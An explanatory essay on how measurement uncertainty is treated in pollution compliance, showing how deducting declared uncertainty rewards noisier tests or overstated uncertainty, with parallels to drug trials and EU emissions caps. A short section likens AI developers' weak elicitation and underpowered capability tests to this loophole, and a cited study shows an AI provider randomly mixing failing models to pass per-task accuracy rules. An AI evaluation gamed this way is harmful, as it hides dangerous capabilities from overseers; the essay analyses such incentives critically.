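# Incentives to inflate measurement uncertainty when doubt favors the regulated party

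## What is measurement uncertainty, and who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that a measured quantity could reasonably have, given the result of measuring it. Every measurement has some uncertainty. It matters legally when a result is close to a legal limit and an official has to decide how to treat the doubt. Many environmental rules favor the company by having the official subtract the uncertainty from the result before comparing it with the limit. A larger uncertainty means a larger deduction, so a company can sometimes benefit from measuring less precisely.

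The British government's guidance *Monitoring stack emissions*, which covers periodic chimney tests in England and Wales, contains a worked example. The permit's emission limit value (ELV), the highest emission it allows, is 10 milligrams of dust per cubic meter of gas (mg/m³). A test team measures 11 mg/m³, with an uncertainty of 15% of the reading, or 1.65 mg/m³. Subtracting this leaves 9.35 mg/m³, so the regulator records an approach to the limit rather than a breach.

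If the team had measured more precisely, with an uncertainty of 5%, subtracting it from the same reading would have left 10.45, and the plant would have been over the limit. The plant passes only if the uncertainty is at least about 9%. Nobody adds the uncertainty to readings below the limit. A reading of 9.5 counts as compliant, although with 15% uncertainty the true value could easily be 10.5.

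### Putting a number on doubt

The usual definitions come from the guide to expressing uncertainty by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), a body of international science and standards organizations. The guide defines standard uncertainty (u) as the uncertainty of a result expressed as a standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Multiplying u by a coverage factor, usually 2 (more exactly, 1.96), gives the expanded uncertainty (U). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range from U below the result to U above it has about a 95% chance of containing the true value.

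For the chimney, U is 1.65 and u is about 0.83, so the 95% interval runs from 9.35 to 12.65. The breach counts as unproven because the limit of 10 lies inside that interval. The plant therefore passed, although it probably exceeded the limit. If we assume a bell curve and have no other information about the plant, the chance that the true concentration was above 10 is nearly nine in ten. The standard of proof is also a little stricter than "95%" suggests. Half of the remaining 5% lies at each end of the interval, so a regulator who deducts the whole of U requires about 97.5% confidence that the limit was exceeded.

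To calculate u, a laboratory lists the sources of error, estimates a standard uncertainty for each and, if the sources are independent, takes the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. Standard uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.6 combine to a u of 1.0, which gives a U of 2.0. Some of the estimates rest on repeated measurements. Others rest on instrument specifications or experience, and Lewandowski and Woodfield, in *Measurement uncertainty*, rank plain judgment as the least defensible basis, open to a large degree of subjectivity. U is therefore an estimate, and the people making it have some discretion over its value.

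U can also miss bias. Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next and averages out to zero, so more observations usually reduce it, but they don't reduce bias. If a sampling probe loses a tenth of the dust to its walls, every reading comes out about 10% low. Ten repeats would still agree closely, and a laboratory that judged its uncertainty from them would report too small a figure. JCGM's standard guide to pass-or-fail decisions, JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every recognized significant systematic effect. An effect that nobody has recognized isn't corrected, and very likely isn't included in U.

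Under a rule that deducts uncertainty from the reading, a low bias helps the company twice, because the deduction comes off a reading that is already too low. The choice of method can introduce such a bias even when the work is done correctly. Speziale and Robinson (2022), in *Envirotech Online*, point out that different standard methods for the same pollutant can give systematically different results. Where a permit leaves the choice of method open, they count that difference as part of the uncertainty.

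Measurements also become unreliable at very low concentrations. The limit of quantification (LOQ) is the lowest concentration that a method can measure with acceptable accuracy. Below it, a laboratory can generally report only that the value is less than the LOQ. If the LOQ is 5 and the legal limit is 3, a result of "less than 5" doesn't show whether the legal limit was exceeded. Longer sampling can help. Speziale and Robinson note that dioxins, toxic by-products of burning, are so scarce in chimney gas that a team usually has to sample for several hours to collect a detectable quantity.

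### Three rules for one reading

A decision rule turns a measurement result and its uncertainty into a pass or a fail. It can give a false pass, which accepts something that breaches the limit, or a false fail, which rejects something that meets it. Metrologists call the risk of a false pass consumer's risk and the risk of a false fail producer's risk. These terms fit goods for sale. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains that the buyer bears the first risk and the maker bears the second. When the measurement is of a chimney's emissions, the neighbors bear the consumer's risk and the plant operator bears the producer's risk.

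Simple acceptance compares the result alone with the limit, so the chimney fails at 11 against a limit of 10. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditors, also calls this rule "shared risk". When a result is right at the limit, a pass or a fail has up to a 50% chance of being wrong, so the neighbors and the operator each bear some of the errors.

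Sharing the risk is meaningful only if someone limits the measurement uncertainty. UKAS gives the example of an item that must lie within 1 unit of its target and measures 0.5 units off. With a standard uncertainty of 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. With a standard uncertainty of 2, the probability that it conforms drops to 37%, and with 10 it drops to 8%. Simple acceptance, which only compares the measured value with the limit, passes the item in all three cases. UKAS concludes that simple acceptance without a limit on uncertainty is not a valid decision rule.

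The chimney example uses the subtraction rule, which deducts the uncertainty from the result. This has the same effect as raising the limit, and the distance between the legal limit and the value above which a result fails is called the guard band. With an uncertainty of 15% of the reading, the operator fails only above about 11.76 mg/m³, so the guard band is 1.76 mg/m³ wide. OIML calls this guarded rejection, and ILAC lists it as "uncritical". False fails become rare, and ILAC puts the risk that a rejected item really conforms at under 2.5%. A wider guard band also produces more false passes, and the neighbors bear the consequences.

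One can also add the uncertainty to the result and pass the plant only if the total is within the limit. At 15% uncertainty, the operator would need a reading of about 8.7 or less. OIML calls this guarded acceptance, and ISO 14253-1, a standard for manufactured parts, uses a version of it as the default for proving conformity. This rule protects the neighbors well, but the operator bears the false fails. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2003) acknowledges that anyone who wants assurance that passed items really conform must tolerate a large risk that a marginally conforming item will not pass. Under this rule, an operator gains by measuring better, since a smaller U leaves more room under the limit.

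A regulator can use more than two verdicts. ILAC describes a scheme with four: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A conditional fail is a result above the limit by less than the guard band. The chimney at 11 would be a conditional fail under this scheme, while in England and Wales the same result counts as compliant.

### Why favor the regulated party?

Statistics can't determine which of these rules to use, because moving the guard band lowers the risk of either false acceptance or false rejection and raises the other. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) treats the choice as a business decision about costs, separate from the technical work of calculating the uncertainty. For a legislature it is a policy decision, which raises the question of why it would pick the rule that lets more pollution through.

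Regulators deduct measurement uncertainty from a reading before comparing it with the limit mostly because of the courts. The first European directives on incineration and combustion did not deal with uncertainty, and regulators could treat any value over the limit as a breach. According to Lewandowski, who worked at the Environment Agency, and Woodfield, experience showed repeatedly that operators could easily challenge this in court. A defendant with a reading of 11 and an interval extending below the limit, to 9.35, can argue that the breach is unproven. If the result is still over the limit after the deduction, that defense is largely gone. The next generation of directives required the deduction, and Speziale and Robinson give legal certainty as its purpose under the later Industrial Emissions Directive.

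Speeding tickets work the same way. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% and a speed limit of 100 km/h. For an officer to be 99.9% sure that a driver was over the limit, the radar must read at least about 107 km/h. Drivers with lower readings get no ticket, including many who were speeding. Few people object, since the state should be able to prove its case before it penalizes somebody.

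Most of the trouble arises when the regulated party chooses who does the measuring. A driver cannot ask the police for a worse radar gun, but a plant operator hires the test team, and the regulator in England and Wales normally accepts the uncertainty that this team has calculated. The regulator does set a maximum permissible uncertainty for the deduction, which is 20% for dust at all but the lowest emission limits and 6% for carbon monoxide. If the team reports more, the regulator deducts only the maximum and investigates why. Speziale and Robinson warn that without such a ceiling, the deduction could encourage a preference for poor laboratories over good ones. They present this as a theoretical possibility and do not report having seen it happen.

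The argument from proof also gets weaker as results accumulate. One reading of 11 leaves real doubt. Suppose ten independent tests average 11, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.83. If all of that is random error, the standard uncertainty of the average is about 0.26, which puts the average almost four standard uncertainties above the limit and leaves hardly any doubt about it. A rule that deducts 15% from each result separately would still find no breach in a run of 11s. (If much of the uncertainty is a bias common to all ten tests, averaging reduces it much less.) Lewandowski and Woodfield argue that a continuing pattern of results over the limit justifies gradually withdrawing the benefit of the doubt. They would scale the response to the probability of a breach, from closer surveillance up to shutting the plant.

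Another objection to automatically subtracting measurement uncertainty from every reading is that low readings can turn negative. Annual averages also come out too low, as do the national emission inventories that rely on them. The deduction makes sense for deciding whether to prosecute, but it makes the data worse for anyone who wants to know how much the plant emits.

ILAC mentions test standards whose limits already allow for typical measurement uncertainty. If a regulator deducts uncertainty from a result before comparing it with such a limit, the company gets the same allowance twice. ISO tells drafters to keep measurement uncertainty out of the limit, whether explicit or implicit, which leaves the decision rule as the only place to account for it.

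### The same question in AI testing

AI developers who test their own models are in a position similar to the plant operator's. Several have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. One example is the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what the model can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Weak elicitation, like the probe that loses dust, lowers the score every time, so repeating the test does not reveal the problem. A small test has a different fault, low statistical power, which means it has a low chance of detecting an effect or a breach that is really there. A developer that treats a model as below the threshold unless the results clearly show otherwise is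 applying the equivalent of the subtraction rule.

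## Why can a noisier measurement pay?

Under the subtraction rule, a noisier measurement helps a plant that is over the limit but not one that is under it. Both results follow from a short formula for the chance of passing.

### The chance of passing

Call the limit L, the plant's true emission m and the standard uncertainty of the measurement u. Assume that the method has no bias and that its errors follow a normal distribution, so that readings scatter around m with a standard deviation of u. The regulator deducts 1.96u from the reading and passes the plant if the remainder is no higher than L. The plant therefore passes if its reading is at most L + 1.96u. That cutoff lies (L + 1.96u − m)/u standard deviations above the true value, so

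chance of passing = Φ((L − m)/u + 1.96)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.96) is 97.5%.

If the limit is 100 and a plant really emits 110, the formula gives the plant a Φ(−0.04), or about 48%, chance of passing when u = 5. That chance rises to 83% when u = 10 and 93% when u = 20, although the plant's emissions haven't changed. A plant that really emits 90 passes more than 99% of the time at each of these uncertainties.

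As u grows, the term (L − m)/u shrinks toward zero, and every plant's chance of passing approaches 97.5%, which is the chance for a plant exactly at the limit whatever the uncertainty. Greater uncertainty therefore raises a violator's chance and lowers a compliant plant's. A bad violator can gain almost 97.5 percentage points, while a compliant plant can lose at most 2.5.

Noise has the same effect under simple acceptance, which deducts nothing, except that everyone moves toward 50%. A violator still gains from noise, but a compliant plant loses a lot and so has a good reason to measure well. The table compares the two rules and a version of the subtraction rule that caps the deduction at 20.

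| Standard uncertainty (u) | Subtraction rule, plant at 90 | Subtraction rule, plant at 110 | Deduction capped at 20, plant at 90 | Deduction capped at 20, plant at 110 | Simple acceptance, plant at 90 | Simple acceptance, plant at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 48% | over 99.9% | 48% | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 83% | 99.8% | 83% | 84% | 16% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 93% | 93% | 69% | 69% | 31% |

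The gain from extra noise depends on how noisy the measurement already is. For the plant at 110, going from u = 5 to u = 6 adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of passing, while going from 20 to 21 adds 0.3. The chance rises fastest when the plant's excess over the limit is about 2.7 times u. The plant then passes only 23% of the time, so the temptation is greatest for an operator whom a decent measurement would probably catch. Noise also helps the worst offenders less. A plant at 150 passes 0.1% of the time with u = 10 and 29% with u = 20.

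Suppose failing a test costs an operator €200,000 in fines and repairs. Raising u from 5 to 10 then saves the plant at 110 about €70,000 per test on average, and costs the plant at 90 about €300. If a precise laboratory charges €2,000 more than a sloppy one, neither operator has a financial reason to hire the precise one.

### Measuring worse, or only claiming to

The formula assumes that the laboratory reports its uncertainty correctly. The true u determines how widely the readings scatter, and the declared U determines how much the regulator deducts. If the declared U does not reflect the true u, the chance of passing becomes Φ((L + U − m)/u).

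Suppose the team measures well, with u = 5, but declares a U of 20 instead of the correct 9.8. Readings from the plant at 110 still cluster around 110, but the cutoff is now 120, two standard deviations higher, so the plant passes about 98% of the time. If the team's U really were 20, the plant would pass only about 84% of the time, because more readings would stray above 120. An operator who is modestly over the limit therefore does best with a good instrument and an exaggerated statement of its uncertainty. A plant at 130 does better with the truly noisy measurement, passing about 16% of the time instead of 2%, because only scatter can bring its reading below 120.

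Speziale and Robinson, who warned in Envirotech Online about rewarding poor laboratories, add that the problem is worse when the stated uncertainty is overly conservative. Overstatement needn't be dishonest, since a chemist who rounds up every uncertainty estimate that rests on judgment is being careful by the usual standards of the trade. Repeat measurements can't always reveal it. If ten readings agree to within 5 and the laboratory declares a standard uncertainty of 10, it can attribute the rest to possible bias.

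### What a cap does

A regulator can cap the deduction, as the one in England and Wales does under *Monitoring stack emissions*. A cap of 20 has no effect until u reaches about 10.2, where 1.96u equals the cap. Beyond that, the deduction stays at 20 while the readings scatter more widely. The plant at 110 has its best chance of passing, 84%, when the deduction reaches the cap, and by u = 20 its chance has fallen to 69%. The compliant plant's chance, at 90, also falls, to 93%, so both operators now want a measurement at least precise enough to stay within the cap.

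The cap doesn't change the incentive to inflate U below 20. Going from u = 5 to u = 10 is as profitable as before, and a team with u = 5 that declares a U of 20 still produces a pass 98% of the time. The cap also doesn't stop noise from helping plants whose emissions exceed the limit plus the cap. The plant at 130 passes about 16% of the time at u = 10.2 and 31% at u = 20.

How much a plant gains from noise depends on the size of the cap. If the cap were 10 instead of 20, the plant at 110 would pass about half the time at any uncertainty of 5 or more, so it would gain almost nothing from added noise. A regulator could also deduct the same fixed amount from every result, whatever uncertainty the laboratory declares. That would remove the benefit of overstating U, but it would in effect raise the limit for everyone, including plants with excellent instruments.

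### Many readings, and an operator who can adjust

Operators usually face more than one test. Suppose a plant must pass twelve independent tests with constant emissions. If it emits at 110, it passes all twelve about once in 6,000 attempts with u = 5, but 11% of the time with u = 10 and 41% with u = 20. Frequent testing therefore catches violators much more often, but still leaves them a strong incentive to make the measurement noisier. Noise now matters to the compliant plant too, because its chance of at least one false fail is 8% with u = 20 and practically zero with u = 5.

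The chance of passing rises if the operator may repeat a failed test and submit the best result. The plant at 110 with u = 5 passes 48% of the time on one attempt and 86% of the time within three.

As long as the errors are random, averaging readings reduces uncertainty just as a better instrument would. The average of 16 readings with u = 20 has a standard uncertainty of 5. If the regulator deducts the uncertainty of the average, the chance that the plant at 110 passes falls from 93% back to 48%, and with 64 readings it falls to 2%. But if the regulator averages the readings and still deducts 39.2, the allowance for a single reading, the plant is practically certain to pass, because the average varies much less than the allowance assumes. Hall (2012), in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt From Uncertainty?*, discusses the many ways a compliance procedure can shift the benefit of the doubt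 between parties, and the treatment of averages can clearly do so.

So far the plant's emissions have been fixed, but in practice an operator can often change them by adding more or less lime to the flue gas or by running the burners differently. Cleaner gas costs money. An operator who wants a 90% chance of passing can emit up to L + 0.68u, which is 103 when u = 5 and almost 114 when u = 20. Under simple acceptance, the same operator would have to stay below 94 when u = 5 and below 74 when u = 20, so a noisier measurement would force it to emit less.

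Under the subtraction rule, an operator that wants a 97.5% chance of passing gains nothing from a noisier measurement if it declares the uncertainty honestly, because it can emit no more than 100 whatever u is. It gains when the deduction is larger than the real scatter justifies. With a true u of 2 and a declared U of 20, it can emit 116 and still pass 97.5% of the time. If the declared U stays fixed while the real scatter shrinks, the safe level approaches L + U, and an operator that knows its emissions well can treat L + U as the real limit. This is worse than a few false passes, because the plant now emits more than it would under a stricter rule.

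### Theories of strategic testing

Economists and statisticians have studied such incentives mainly in drug approval, where a company that may already suspect its drug is useless pays for the trial that could get it approved. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, models this as a game. The regulator first announces how it will decide. The company, which knows more about the drug, then chooses whether to spend c on a trial that could earn it b if the drug is approved. If the drug is useless, the trial is worth running only when the chance of a false approval exceeds c/b, so the regulator can deter companies with useless drugs by keeping that chance below c/b.

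*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts this deterrent level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last and largest stage before approval. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) explains that this is the average trial cost of $119.2 million divided by $802 million, the average research spending per approved drug, used as a proxy for profit. For the best-selling tenth of drugs, with sales 5.5 times the average, the level falls to 2.7%.

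How much a test deters therefore depends on what is at stake, but a standard 5% threshold does not vary with the stakes. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If it brings $1 billion, the company expects to make $40 million. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one and all of them go to trial, 56% of the approved drugs are useless, even though the regulator applied the test correctly every time.

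Bates and colleagues also worked through simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration rules, assuming total trial costs of $50 million. When a company must succeed in two separate trials, a placebo wins approval 0.0625% of the time, and a company that tests one in the hope of a $10 billion profit loses $44 million on average. When success in either of two trials is enough, the placebo wins approval 4.94% of the time and the company earns $444 million on average. They note that this second rule is looser than the agency's usual practice. As with the chimney tests, the applicant's prospects depend heavily on whether it has to pass every time or only once.

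Noise enters these models when the company can design its own trial. Bates and colleagues observe that a sponsor who submits a known placebo would prefer small trials, because they cost less and have a higher variance. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) prove a version of this in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, using a model in which the company pays for each patient and chooses how many to enroll, between a minimum and a maximum. If its product is worse than the existing one and it runs a trial at all, its best choice is always to enroll the minimum.

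Suppose an existing drug cures half of patients, a new one cures 45%, and approval is tested at the 5% level. By the normal approximation that Hossain and colleagues use, the new drug wins approval about 1.8% of the time in a trial of 20 patients, 0.4% with 100, and 0.01% with 400. Noise helps the company, as it did with the chimney. But because the company has to prove its case here, noise can only raise a bad drug's chance toward 5%, compared with 97.5% for a violator under the subtraction rule.

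Tetenov deals with cheap, noisy trials by making the test stricter as the trial gets cheaper. If a company spends a tenth as much on its trial, the permitted chance of a false approval also falls to a tenth. The subtraction rule instead gives the cheap, noisy test a larger allowance. Tetenov leaves open whether the stricter test is the best a regulator can do, or whether the regulator should discourage some trial designs altogether.

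Bates and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a license that caps the company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. The license deters bluffing if its average value to a company with a useless drug is no more than the cost of the trial. The profit cap divided by the trial cost must therefore be an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug doesn't work. A noisier trial no longer helps the bluffer, because this condition limits the average payout however much the results vary.

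A regulator can handle repeated attempts in a similar way. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) let the company keep collecting data and stop whenever it likes, and identify the contracts under which a useless product still earns no expected profit. In their scheme, a useless drug's running evidence score has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could promise $200 million at that score, and a company that knew its drug was useless would still expect no profit from entering it.

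*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of license to companies that sell AI services, and finds a case where the provider gains by adding randomness. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate on each of two tasks. One model scores 90% and 60%, and another scores 60% and 90%, so both fail. If the company sends each request to one of the two at random, it averages 75% on both tasks and complies without improving either model. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing and a further technical condition holds. A checklist of separate requirements usually doesn't meet the condition on mixtures.

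These results apply only partly to pollution. A drug company with a bad product can choose not to apply for approval, but a plant operator has to be tested, so the cost of the test can't deter it. Tetenov's strict thresholds also suit settings with an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals, whereas the number of chimneys is limited. The operator can still choose how much to emit and how well to measure. The models are useful here because a regulator can use them to calculate what the worst participant can earn from a less informative test.

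### When the law rewards not knowing

A company can also choose not to measure. In the formula, this is equivalent to an infinite u, which gives even the worst violator a 97.5% chance of passing. Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, has argued that courts treat such companies even more generously.

People who sue over an illness that appears years after exposure to a chemical need research showing that the chemical can cause it. Wagner (1997) reported in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. The manufacturer was in the best position to do this research but had the least interest in doing it, because without it the manufacturer could generally avoid liability. Wagner calls this effect "immunity for ignorance".

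Testing, however, could give plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Some American courts gave a complete defense to manufacturers that had done state-of-the-art research, but others didn't, and plaintiffs typically chose where to sue. If a court found the research program even slightly inadequate, the company lost the defense, and its adverse results could still be used against it.

The missing research doesn't by itself prove that manufacturers were avoiding liability. Testing is expensive, and Wagner also blames failures in the market and in government programs. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) extends the argument to environmental statutes, most of which don't require companies to study the harm they cause. A company that volunteers unfavorable findings is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner,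 2024) describes how corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that would establish it.

Emission permits rule out the simplest version of this strategy because they oblige the operator to test. Any remaining ignorance then has to come from the quality of the test. Wagner's distinction between uncertainty that science can't resolve and uncertainty that persists because nobody made a reasonable effort is useful here. Courts made the plaintiffs bear both kinds. As an example of the first, she cites a calculation that it would take three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones to show, with 95% confidence, a cancer rate below one in a million in animals. Basic toxicity tests are affordable, so the uncertainty left by their absence is of the second kind.

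A regulator that deducts all of the declared uncertainty makes the same mistake. It is reasonable to give an operator the benefit of doubt that no competent laboratory could have removed, but much harder to justify a deduction for doubt that comes from a badly maintained instrument. Speziale and Robinson insist in Envirotech Online that the capabilities of instruments and methods determine uncertainty, and that a regulator can't set a figure without considering what is achievable. That is a good argument against an impossibly low cap, and it suggests setting the cap at the uncertainty that a competent laboratory achieves.

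### What holds operators back

Several things discourage operators from exploiting the subtraction rule, but they don't deter poor measurement and overstated uncertainty equally well. Cost is the least reliable deterrent, because precise work usually costs more, which gives operators another reason to measure poorly. Cost discourages noisy measurement only where the operator already owns a good instrument, or where false fails lead to expensive retests and shutdowns.

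Process control is a stronger restraint for instruments that measure continuously. If an operator uses the readings to decide how much lime or ammonia to add, a noisy signal wastes chemicals and may hide a fault until it becomes expensive. This restraint doesn't apply to a test team that visits twice a year. It also doesn't discourage overstated uncertainty, since the operator can run the plant on accurate readings while the laboratory attaches an inflated U to them.

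Auditors are better placed to deal with overstatement. They can recalculate the uncertainty, ask for the evidence behind each entry and compare the total with what other laboratories report for the same method. In England and Wales, the regulator's check starts only when the declared uncertainty is above the maximum, so it would miss a laboratory that could achieve half the maximum but declares a value just below it.

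Reputation plays no part in Tetenov's model, which covers a single encounter, but it matters in practice because operators deal with the same regulator for years. A laboratory known for imprecise work may lose customers who need accurate results, but it may attract operators just over the limit. Hossain and colleagues point out that a drug company takes high legal and reputational risks if it falsifies results, but is free to decide how large a trial to run. Similarly, an operator that hires the least precise laboratory its permit allows has falsified nothing and broken no rule, so it puts its reputation at little risk.

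## How do EU rules cap the uncertainty an industrial operator may subtract?

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), known as the Industrial Emissions Directive, sets maximum uncertainties, as percentages, for instruments that continuously monitor a plant's chimneys. The operator deducts the maximum uncertainty from a reading before comparing it with the emission limit. Annex V covers large combustion plants, such as power stations, and Annex VI covers waste incinerators.

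An automated measuring system (AMS) is fixed at the plant and measures emissions continuously. Combustion plants with a heat input of 100 megawatts or more must have one for sulfur dioxide (SO2), nitrogen oxides (NOx) and dust, and gas-fired plants also need one for carbon monoxide (CO). Incinerators must also monitor organic carbon, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and hydrogen fluoride (HF), though authorities can grant some exemptions.

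### The caps

Both annexes cap the 95% confidence interval of a single result at a set percentage of the emission limit value (ELV) when the plant is emitting at that limit. "Interval" could mean the whole range or half of it. A guide from the European Commission's science service, *JRC Reference Report on Monitoring of Emissions to Air and Water* (Brinkmann, Both and colleagues, 2018), treats the percentages as expanded uncertainties, so a 20% cap allows plus or minus 20%. The table applies the caps to the daily limits for waste incinerators, using the NOx limit for larger plants.

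| Pollutant | Cap (% of ELV) | Daily ELV (mg/m³) | Deduction (mg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| SO2 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| NOx | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| Dust | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Organic carbon | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| HCl | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| HF | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |

Annex V sets the same percentages, but only for CO, SO2, NOx and dust. The caps are older than the Directive. Lewandowski and Woodfield list the same figures for the earlier directives on waste incineration and large combustion plants.

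### One half-hour of nitrogen oxides

Suppose the AMS at a large incinerator records an average of 294 mg/m³ of NOx over half an hour, in dry gas at 0°C and normal air pressure. The operator first has to correct for oxygen. Otherwise it could meet any concentration limit by blowing extra air into the chimney. The limits for incinerators assume that the gas contains 11% oxygen, and the correction is

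corrected value = measured value × (21 − reference oxygen) / (21 − measured oxygen)

If the gas contains 9% oxygen, the corrected value is 294 × 10/12, or 245 mg/m³. The correction adds some uncertainty. If the true oxygen level were 9.5%, the correct value would be 256 mg/m³.

The operator then deducts 40 for uncertainty, which leaves a validated half-hourly average of 205. An incinerator can meet the half-hourly limits by keeping every validated average at or below 400 mg/m³, or by keeping 97% of them over the year at or below 200. The half-hour at 205 passes the first test. Under the second, it counts toward the 3% that may exceed 200.

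The daily average is the average of the validated half-hours, and it may not exceed 200. If the corrected readings for a day average 230, the validated average is 190 and the plant complies, although its corrected readings were 15% over the limit. In practice, the plant breaches the daily limit only when its corrected readings average more than 240.

An operator might prefer to have no reading at all for a half-hour when emissions are high. The European Union lets an incinerator discard no more than five half-hourly averages a day and ten daily averages a year because of monitor malfunction or maintenance. Without these limits, a violator would benefit more from a monitor that often broke down than from a noisy one.

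For large combustion plants, which work with hourly averages, the European Union requires that no validated monthly average exceed the ELV, that no validated daily average exceed 110% of it, and that 95% of the validated hourly averages in a year stay within 200% of it. For a newer coal plant of 100 to 300 megawatts with a NOx limit of 200, the deduction raises the thresholds for measured values from 200 to 240 for monthly averages, from 220 to 260 for daily averages, and from 400 to 440 for hourly averages. Smaller combustion plants that monitor continuously use the same deduction, under the annex *Monitoring of Emissions and Assessment of Compliance* to a separate directive.

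Only some of the Industrial Emissions Directive's rules let operators subtract measurement uncertainty. For plants that use organic solvents, the average of the valid readings must meet the limit without any deduction. The same applies to waste water from incinerators, although a small number of exceedances are permitted.

### Flat or actual uncertainty?

The operator in this example deducted a flat 40 mg/m³, regardless of how good its instrument was, because the annexes have operators subtract "the value of the confidence interval specified" in the list of caps. Graham (2021), in *The European Union's Large Combustion Plant BREF*, describes the same procedure for power plants but notes that practice varies somewhat between member states.

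The alternative is to deduct the uncertainty actually found and use the cap only to decide whether the measurement is good enough. The regulator in England and Wales does something close to this for periodic tests. A 2024 amendment calls for a common compliance method, and the European Commission's letter about that method, *Article 15a of the IED 2.0* (2024), proposed this approach for the whole EU.

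The two versions have opposite effects on the incentive to measure well. Suppose the incinerator's daily NOx limit is 200 and the cap is 40. Assume for now that any error lasts all day, as a calibration error would. The table shows the chance of passing on one day.

| True daily average (mg/m³) | Flat deduction, U = 20 | Flat deduction, U = 40 | Actual deduction, U = 20 | Actual deduction, U = 40 |
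|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 97.5% | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| 250 | 16% | 31% | 0.2% | 31% |

If the operator at 220 replaces a poor instrument with a good one, its chance of passing rises from 84% to 97.5% under the flat deduction but falls from 84% to 50% under the actual one. The operator at 250 benefits from a noisier instrument under both deductions, but much more under the actual one.

Under the flat deduction, a plant can emit more if its measurements are more precise. An operator who wants a 97.5% chance of passing each day can run at 200 if U is 40 and at 220 if U is 20. If the operator subtracts the actual U instead, it can run at 200 in both cases. The flat deduction therefore leads to better instruments but also more pollution, at least from operators who use the whole allowance.

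The incentive is much stronger than in a single test if the errors are random from one half-hour to the next, because averaging 48 half-hours then reduces an uncertainty of 40 mg/m³ to about 6. An operator that still deducts the full 40 from each half-hour can run at about 234 and be almost sure of passing. With a better instrument, whose half-hourly uncertainty is 10, it could deduct only 10 and would have to stay below about 209 to be as sure. The poor instrument would therefore let it run at a NOx level 25 mg/m³ higher every day. This incentive arises only when the deduction depends on the instrument.

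Whether the flat deduction exceeds the actual uncertainty depends on the pollutant. Lewandowski and Woodfield estimated the uncertainty of one type of automatic HCl analyzer at 18%, so an operator who deducts the full 40% cap subtracts more than twice the estimated uncertainty. For a CO analyzer they estimated 12%, slightly more than the 10% cap that the operator deducts.

### Testing the instrument

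A cap on uncertainty has little effect unless someone checks the instrument. Operators must follow the standards of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) where these exist. The two most relevant here are EN 15267-3, which covers the certification of instruments before installation, and EN 14181, which covers their calibration and use at the plant.

For certification, known as quality assurance level 1 (QAL1), the manufacturer usually commissions an outside body to test the instrument in the laboratory and then in the field. To pass, the instrument must have a total uncertainty at least 25% below the legal maximum, which for NOx means at most 15% of the ELV instead of 20%. Brinkmann and colleagues say this margin leaves room for the uncertainty that the individual installation adds. Because the squares of independent uncertainties add, an instrument at 15% leaves room for another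 13% from other sources, rather than 5%, before the total reaches 20%.

The certifier must also test the instrument over a range that extends to no more than 1.5 times the daily ELV for incinerators, or 2.5 times for large combustion plants. The lowest concentration the instrument can quantify must be no more than 8% of the top of that range. These conditions make it harder to certify an instrument at high concentrations and then use it at low ones.

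QAL2 takes place at the plant at least every five years. An accredited or officially approved laboratory measures the chimney gas with the standard reference method (SRM), the prescribed method against which others are checked, while the AMS measures the same gas. The laboratory takes at least 15 pairs of measurements, spread over at least three days, and uses them to calculate a calibration line that converts the AMS signal into a concentration. It also calculates the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods, which has to be small enough.

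Speziale (2019), in *Puzzle piece 4*, a presentation for the waste-to-energy industry, gives the inputs for this variability test. The cap for NOx is 40 mg/m³, equivalent to a standard deviation of 40/1.96, or 20.4 mg/m³. For 15 pairs of measurements, the laboratory multiplies this by 0.976, so the AMS passes if the standard deviation of the differences is at most 19.9 mg/m³.

With only 15 pairs, the result depends partly on chance. If the errors are normally distributed, an instrument whose true scatter is exactly at the maximum passes about half the time. The pass rate rises to about 95% if the scatter is 25% below the maximum and falls to about 14% if it is 25% above. Most instruments that are clearly too noisy therefore fail, and an operator who wants to be confident of passing needs an instrument with scatter well below the maximum.

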